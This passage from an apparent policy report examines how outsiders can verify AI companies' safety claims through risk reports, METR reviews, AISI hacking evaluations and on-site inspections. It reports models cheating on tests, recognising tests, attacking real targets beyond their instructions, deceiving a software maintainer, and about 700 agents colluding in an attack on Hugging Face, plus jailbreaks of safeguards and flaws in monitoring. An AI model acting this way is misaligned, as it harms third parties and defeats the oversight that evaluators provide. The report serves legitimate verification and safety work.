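Jennifer Wang and colleagues came closer to comparing what companies say with what they do in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned eight promises that companies had made to the White House in 2023 into a scoring rubric and applied it to 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. On the promise to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But the researchers could score only behaviour that the companies had made public, so a zero for security might mean that a company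 failed to protect its weights, or that it protected them well but did not disclose how. Someone would have to see the company's unpublished material to know which.

### METR and the early-warning threshold

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Two of its reviews concern automated research and development, where the risk is that AI takes over so much of the work of building AI that AI advances faster than the precautions.

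In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR wrote that with only the report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. A regulator with only the report could therefore have rejected a claim that was probably true.

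The August report covered models up to 15 July. Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a large majority of the code it merged, and that AI sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. It rated the risk as low and said that its models had not met the threshold for further safeguards. It also said that it was less confident than before, because models had begun to score too well on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further improvement. Webull carries a summary of these claims.

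Anthropic then gave METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's work was accelerating.

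*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

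METR's finding is therefore close to what Anthropic had written privately. Both thought it plausible that the speed-up was more than twofold. Anthropic still told the public that its models had not met the threshold, and the wording of the threshold allowed it to say so.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) paraphrases that wording as two conditions. First, Anthropic observes capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the doubling is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

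Anthropic and a critic could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the company had met these conditions. Suppose capabilities are improving at 2.2 times the old rate, and extra hiring alone would have brought the rate to 1.3 times. AI has then multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.7. Anthropic has not reached the threshold if it means a doubling caused by AI alone, but has reached it if it means an overall doubling in which AI is plausibly the main cause.

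The baseline is also loose, because someone has to decide how long a fast period must last to count as "sustained". If a company's index now rises by 20 points a year, that is double its old average of 10, but not double the rate of 12 a year it reached during one good half-year. The word "expects" is even harder to apply. A company that measures a factor of 1.97 and sees the pace rising has good reason to expect a factor of two, so on a strict reading it might have crossed the threshold before its measurements reached two.

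Probably the most serious omission from the conditions, as Cotra gives them, is how sure Anthropic must be. If the best estimate is 1.97 and errors are about equally likely in either direction, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is not far below half. Anthropic could then honestly say either "We do not believe we have crossed it" or "we may well have crossed it". But the threshold is meant to give early warning, and missing a crossing is worse than a false alarm. A company should therefore be much more than half sure that it has not crossed the threshold before it says so, and nobody could have been that sure with an estimate so close to two.

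METR agreed that the risk was low, but the problem remains. A company sets an early-warning threshold below the level of serious danger so that it has time to prepare. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, by the time it reaches this threshold. How the threshold is interpreted therefore affects when those protections are due.

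Anthropic's loose wording is defensible because its most concrete tests were saturating, and a threshold tied to them might have stopped measuring anything useful. But a policy could still name the baseline period, state the probability at which a crossing counts, and give the decision to a third party when the company and its reviewer disagree, without relying on any single test. In November it was still unsettled whether Anthropic had met the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the project and spoke only for herself, thought it already had. She relied on METR's companion assessment of acceleration at Anthropic. METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from that assessment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised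 a further report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR could make its criticism only because Anthropic gave it access. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR had worked under tighter terms for its review of another section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. That review was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the review's conclusions did not change.

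### Commitments and omissions

A published document is good evidence of what a company has promised. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level (ASL-4) by the time a model reached the third (ASL-3). In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the release with the promise and found that the detailed warning-sign tests for ASL-4 were missing. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

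The journalist could make this comparison without access to the company, which is an advantage of documents. But Anthropic had changed the promise before it was due, and the change was easy to miss because the company explained it in a marked-up PDF rather than in the main version history. SB 53 improves on this by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days, though they can still weaken the framework.

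Documents are much poorer evidence about what a company has left out, sometimes because the company does not know about it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively downgraded its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, but even a careful reader of the February report at the time would have had no reason to suspect the gap. A check of which filters were running might have found it.

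Selective testing is hard to detect because readers of a system card can't tell whether the company dropped any tests. A regulator could ask for a list of every test the company had planned and look for those with no result. This would help only if the company wrote down its plans before it ran the tests.

### The case for disclosure alone

Some people would require only disclosure. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the main author of America's AI Action Plan, has proposed transparency measures as a common-sense part of AI regulation, according to the index team's article, which Writing Partners (2026) reposted. The argument for requiring only disclosure is largely about cost. A company already has most of the information, so publishing it costs little compared with months of outside inspection, and the state need not hire scarce experts or delay a release while they work. Rival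 companies, journalists and researchers check the information for free. A law can also punish lies, as SB 53 does with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's prospectus gives this argument some support. American securities law makes a company liable to investors for material misstatements in such a filing. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it might be about to meet a threshold that it had told the public in August it had not met. The threat of liability may have made the company more candid, but this is weak evidence because the almost three months of progress between the two statements could also explain the difference.

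Liability also works only when someone discovers that a statement is false. With the filters, Anthropic found the gap itself, and nobody outside the company would have known to sue. SB 53 excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, which is fair but leaves the public exposed to the consequences of honest mistakes. Vague wording protects a company even more. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that "not yet by a factor of 2" was false when the private estimate was just below two, even though METR thought it gave readers the wrong impression. And $1 million is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

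Disclosure rules are worth having because they are inexpensive and give a later verifier something to check against. They are enough on their own where a false claim would do little harm or outsiders can easily test it. They are not enough for the claim that a model doesn't help novices make biological weapons, because a penalty imposed after the harm would come too late. Legislators could improve disclosure at little cost by giving a regulator the unredacted text. An official with the private version of Anthropic's August report would have read then that the company might already have passed a doubling, which the public learned only in November.

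## Tests of the model's behaviour

A regulator can have outsiders test a developer's new model instead of relying on what the developer has written about it. AISI has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. It publishes enough about its methods and results to show how such a test works and how much a regulator could conclude from one.

### From a danger to a number

Evaluators first choose a danger and turn it into a question they can test. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it in effect asked whether the model, given access to a small, weakly defended company network, could take it over without human help.

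The evaluator then builds tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds. The first is a puzzle in which the model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each puzzle tests only one skill, and a real attacker has to carry out dozens of steps in the right order. AISI had therefore also built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours.

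The next step is *elicitation*, which means drawing out the model's best performance. The evaluator wants to know what the model could do for a determined user, so it supplies tools, allows several attempts and sets a generous budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute, as a trusted testing partner, can also switch off the developers' filters to measure what the model can do without them.

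For a long simulation, the simplest score is the number of attempts that reach the end. Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and was the first model to finish any. AISI also counted the steps completed in each attempt. Mythos Preview averaged 22, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A careful evaluator also reads the record of each attempt, because a model can reach the goal by a shortcut the testers didn't intend. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Counting a cheat as a success overstates the model's skill at the intended task, though an ability to break rules may itself be relevant to the risk of hacking.

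Finally, the evaluator reports the score together with the test conditions. The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms, so AISI wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI also set no pass mark, in line with its policy of not giving models a yes-or-no verdict.

### What developers have let AISI test

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies agreed to hand over new models for testing before release. But before the July 2024 general election, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee called on the next government to name any company that had refused access and to publish the company's reasons.

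Testers then gained more access. In November and December 2024 AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements under which both institutes had tried to break the company's protections against biological misuse. By 2026 AISI was testing an unreleased OpenAI model with its hacking filters off, which ordinary customers cannot do. None of these tests requires access to the model's weights or internal activity.

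AISI measures safeguards partly by the effort it takes to defeat them. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of testing, up to December 2025. AISI's staff got past the protections of every system they tested, but the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. A figure in hours is more useful to a regulator than a finding that a safeguard failed, because the regulator can compare it with how long the attackers it worries about would keep trying. The figure may not last, though, because two months later AISI announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

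The public may also not see the results of pre-release testing until after the model is released. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and AISI published its findings about the model's behaviour on 28 September.

### Three successes in ten

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it in May 2026. Ten attempts are too few to show that the model had become twice as good in a month.

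Suppose a model has a fixed probability of finishing on each attempt, and the attempts don't affect one another. If that probability were 7%, three or more successes in ten would happen about one time in forty. If it were 65%, three or fewer would be about equally rare. Three successes in ten are reasonably compatible with any probability in between, so the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. For six in ten, the same calculation gives about 26% to 88%.

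The large overlap between the two intervals doesn't settle whether the two versions differ. It is better to calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, they would have split six to three, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time, which is much too often to rule out luck.

The newer version was probably better. It also finished AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. But a regulator defending a decision based only on the Last Ones results would want more runs. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, it would need around 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

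Evaluators have some ways to address this problem. Counting the steps a model completes gives more information per attempt than counting only whether it finishes. AISI has also released a tool that keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise enough, so that money is spent where it reduces uncertainty most. A few runs are enough when the difference between models is large. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 12 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Twelve successes in 12 runs give an interval of about 74% to 100% for the success rate, so the newer model is clearly better at this task.

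### Attacks that nobody requested

A hacking test of this sort measures what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. The study AISI published in September instead tested whether GPT-6 Astra would go beyond its instructions and attack simulated targets outside the scope of its task. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model worked in an isolated environment with no internet connection and with OpenAI's hacking filters off. AISI also gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task.

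Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the still older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, these percentages imply at least 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Even with only 48 runs each, a gap that wide would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred, so the evidence for a difference is much stronger here than for the two versions of Mythos Preview. The zero for GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence, because if that model also had 48 runs, its true rate could be about as high as the 6.3% observed for Sol.

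Vague instructions may explain some of these attacks but not all of them. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, so one could argue that some of the attacks were authorised. AISI anticipated this objection and rewrote the instructions to say that only certain listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on an outside target.

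AISI's result, which makes Astra look much more dangerous than its predecessor, Sol, is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, and reports an experiment in which both models worked on extremely hard hacking puzzles with a forbidden target within reach. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did.

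Both results could be right, because the two experiments gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. Part of the gap in AISI's figures might also come from skill, since a less skilled model could start as many attacks but complete fewer. But AISI found that Astra engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than the older models, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Two regulators who had each seen a different one of these experiments would have ranked the models in opposite orders, each with some confidence.

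### How much a clean result shows

On 9 September, before AISI published, OpenAI added a warning to its card that a zero in the forbidden-target experiment did not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use. There is a simple way to work out how much a zero does show, at least for situations like those in the test.

Let *p* be the true rate of failure. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%, and for large *n* that is approximately

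*p* = 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%. In a product used a million times a day, that would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true rate might be far lower, or zero, but 300 trials are too few to show that. To lower the limit to one in a million, an evaluator would need three million clean trials, and a rate at that limit would still mean one failure a day.

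Three million trials may be affordable for short questions with automatic scoring, but they are far too expensive for long tasks. A typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and three million about $500 million.

These figures may overstate failures in ordinary use, because evaluators choose unusually difficult situations. If only one use in 10,000 resembled the test, a million daily uses would include 100 such cases, and a 1% failure rate would produce one failure a day. The test doesn't measure how often such situations arise, so somebody has to estimate that separately. OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by simulating Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received roughly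 half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Real tasks are more representative than invented ones, though OpenAI cautions that work inside the company differs from what its customers do.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 tasks that the model attempts ten times each. If it behaves the same way on every attempt at a given task, the evaluator has only 30 independent observations, and the limit rises from 1% to 10%. Trials can also affect one another directly. In a test that AISI ran in July 2026, one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. Failures also cluster once a product is on sale, because a user who finds a way past a safeguard can publish it and thousands of others can copy it.

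The usual response is to use more varied tasks and to analyse repeated attempts as a group, and AISI has published a statistical method for doing so. This makes the estimate of uncertainty more accurate, but usually also larger. It can't account for kinds of situations that nobody thought to test.

### Why presence is easier to show than absence

One fair success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only reflect weak testing. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a test that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office systems that came first.

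Human testers can also mistake their own failure to break a system for evidence that it is safe. CAISI, the American institute, found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users, and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, its staff found an attack that worked about half the time. If they had stopped at their first assessment, they would have reported in good faith that the protections held.

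Experts also find it difficult to predict which tasks models will remain unable to do. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports that the model solved 30% of the company's medium challenges, 39% of its hard ones and none in its top category. The higher score on the hard challenges suggests that Irregular's ranking of difficulty doesn't quite match what is difficult for models, so the zero in the top category is a poor guide to how long that category will remain unsolved. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try.

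Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and sometimes underperform in tests. Forkast reports that Apollo Research saw signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised a test in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. AISI named this kind of recognition as the main limitation of its September result. To address it, AISI compared the simulated behaviour with what models had done in real incidents, and concluded only that Astra could "possibly" attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

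AISI deals with the general problem by presenting its hacking results as minimum capabilities. A regulator can use a minimum to show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, but a developer needs a maximum to show that its model is below the threshold. No test provides a maximum directly. The best available substitute is to try hard to elicit the capability and fall well short of the threshold, which leaves a margin for the possibility that someone else might do somewhat better. This argument is weaker now that models no longer fail most of AISI's tests.

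Showing that a capability exists in a simulation also does not show that it will cause harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. This is a good reason not to read "3 of 10" as a forecast of disaster, but a weaker reason to doubt the number, since the public version of a model has safeguards and real networks may have people defending them. AISI answered the complaint that its first network was too easy by adding security software and leaving no deliberate way in, though Zero Energy still had no human defenders. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It also said that the simulated network may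 be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### Faulty tests and changed models

Evaluators also make ordinary mistakes. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. In September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original tests. Such errors can raise or lower a score. The router error made the network easier to take over, whereas a broken tool or an unsolvable task would make a capable model look weak.

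AISI disclosed its error alongside the result, and plans to test future models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside it. This is the right response, but it depends on the evaluator noticing the error. A regulator could require evaluators to keep full records of every run, so that a second team can look for faults the first missed. It could also ask for a trial in which a human expert solves each task by the intended route. This would reveal impossible tasks before a model's zero score on them was taken as reassurance.

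Even a flawless test can become out of date when the developer changes the model. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name and were about a month apart. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, after the Zero Energy results, OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stricter safeguards against risky requests. If so, the result is still good evidence of the model's underlying ability, but weak evidence of what a customer could get the public version to do.

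Evaluators can test again, but each round takes time and money. Without cryptographic proof that the tested model is the released one, they mostly have to rely on the developer's word that nothing has changed.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. If legislators wrote a particular simulation into law, every new model could be completing it within a year, and it would no longer distinguish one model from another.

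### When the test does the damage

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a routine hacking test. The institute had been comparing two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive one of its maintainers. A maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

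Both Sol actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5 runs. The actions therefore occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 Sol runs (3%). These percentages call for more caution than most, because the actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity and some agents used what others had left behind.

AISI stressed that no agent had broken out of its test environment. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools and partly to match what a human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' filters, and some of its prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. But in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so the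 faulty prompts only partly explain the misbehaviour.

A second outside tester reported similar behaviour by leading models on 4 August, the day AISI disclosed the incident, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). CyberScoop identifies that tester as Irregular.

Outside testing of dangerous models carries its own risks, but AISI argues that it is better for such behaviour to surface in a test than after wide release. People who would use a model for harm will not run it in a contained environment or publish what went wrong. AISI's argument is reasonable as long as the test is safer than the release. The July test was less safe than it should have been, because AISI had nothing in place to watch it as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI detected it three days later through general security monitoring. It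 stopped every run within an hour of finding the problem.

AISI has since promised real-time monitoring, tighter control of internet access and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off, which makes testing safer but less realistic, because a real attacker would have the internet and a model without it may do worse. AISI hopes that finer controls will let agents reach only what they need.

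After the incidents, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing. Closer supervision of testers would be sensible, but if the review leads OpenAI to give fewer evaluators access to models without filters, regulators will learn less about what those models can do.

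## Inspection inside the company

An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model cannot see how the developer trained it, whether the company's monitors were running or what its engineers were worried about. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let small outside teams in to examine these things. The companies gave each team different terms, which affect how much a regulator can conclude from their findings.

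### What each kind of access reveals

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the least an auditor should have, because it gives concrete evidence about the system under audit. An auditor can easily repeat the queries and use the same method on any kind of model, and the developer has to reveal few secrets. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong now that models sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

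White-box access helps most with claims that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a model fails every question about growing a dangerous virus. An evaluator who has the weights can retrain it briefly on harmless biology problems and ask again. If it now succeeds, it probably had most of the knowledge already and was refusing or underperforming. If it still fails, the claim of inability is stronger, though better retraining might still succeed. The evaluator can also search the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test, but these methods are still unreliable.

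Most outside audits of leading models in 2024 were black-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for giving auditors more access. It argued that auditors with white-box access can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and retrain it. It also called for "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and the company's internal test results, so that auditors could examine how the developer had built the model. The paper argued that technical, physical and legal safeguards could keep the risk of leaks low.

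The companies have since conceded much of this in principle. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states the aim of closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds a reason that the events of that summer illustrated. A model can do damage inside the company long before anyone tests the release version, and the danger often depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment.

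| Access | What a verifier can do with it | Claims it mainly helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers | That a model has an ability, or that a safeguard holds against a given attack |
| White-box | Retrain the model and study its internal activity | That a model lacks an ability |
| Code and training records | See which data and rewards shaped the model | How the developer built it |
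| Logs of use and monitoring | See what models did inside the company, and which monitors were on | Whether the company kept to its policies |
| Staff | Ask what went wrong and where the records are | That the company has left nothing out |

A regulator should choose the type of access based on the claim it is checking. An inspector trying to find the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters, for example, would have needed the company's logs rather than the model's weights.

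*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and others, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from an audit of a system over a limited period (AAL-1) to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor (AAL-4). For the near term, it recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the leading companies. These recommendations are modest and probably realistic. But at the lower levels, an inspector who reads logs supplied by the company still has to trust that the company hasn't edited them.

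### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total.

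METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to work out how the test was scored. Nobody could have established this by prompting a finished model, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records of what the agents had written.

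For three people to read 70,000 items in six days, each would have had to get through almost 4,000 a day, or about eight a minute for eight hours. They therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

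This weakens some of the findings more than others. A second team could easily recount the messages, but conclusions about what hundreds of agents were trying to do depend on interpreting their reasoning, and unreliable software did much of that interpretation. Inspectors can partly guard against this by reading a random sample of the raw messages themselves. If 300 such messages showed no sign of a motive that the AI analysis had missed, then fewer than 1% of all the messages would probably contain one, by the same arithmetic as for clean test results. But 1% of 70,000 messages is 700, which is enough for a small group of agents to conspire.

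According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI and Anthropic give it access and tokens. It therefore had no fee to lose by criticising OpenAI, but it needed OpenAI's permission to return after the first two days, which gave it some reason to soften any criticism.

METR and Redwood ran a separate exercise at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, to find weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its internal agents. Each sent one researcher. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. The researchers could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad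 summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions.

They found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has since patched those that affected its production safeguards. This seems to have worked well for improving OpenAI's security, but it was poor verification for outsiders because a reader of the summary cannot tell whether anything is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

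### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, was much longer. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research, and whether anything would soon slow the improvement down.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it saw. The material included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of training methods, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. The scope of these was wide, but the two sides had fixed it beforehand and it excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic refused to supply relevant information.

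METR measured progress with Anthropic's own index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The index grew 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onward as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

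An outsider could not have calculated this figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic estimated 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's estimate is higher because it included newer models that the company had not released. Three of these had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. As thezvi notes, someone looking only at the public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace.

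METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.6, which is less than a doubling. After eleven weeks of inspection, the company and its critics could therefore still disagree about whether the company had crossed its early-warning threshold.

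In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree. If half the time needed to develop a model is spent waiting for experiments to finish, making the other half 12 times as fast would speed up the whole process by a factor of only about 1.8. Employees may well know things that were never recorded, but their numerical estimates need to be checked against the records.

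The length of the assessment mattered too. METR says that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was still not confident when it finished. A team that had left after six days might have published a view that METR later abandoned.

METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, whom it believed to be the company's best-informed people on the subject. They met METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis. Anything this complicated would be hard to inspect without such help. But Anthropic's staff therefore shaped part of the evidence, and readers have to trust that METR would have noticed anything missing from a chart.

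### The dispute over redaction

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including the analysis of the bottlenecks, but left METR free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. As a result, METR wrote, the public has to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal".

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a defence that ETV Bharat reproduces in full, he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster and so worsen the danger METR is worried about. He added that the material was commercially sensitive.

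The roadmap argument is good, and better than the usual plea of commercial secrecy. If one page of the report explained which change in training had brought the most progress, a rival could copy the change within weeks. But the argument justifies removing only passages like that. Readers cannot tell whether a gap in the report held a useful training method or merely an awkward number, and Anthropic, which decided what to remove, was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Nothing suggests that Anthropic acted in bad faith. It let METR publish an uncomfortable conclusion, and METR could say openly how much was missing. But the public would have seen much the same gaps if Anthropic had acted in bad faith.

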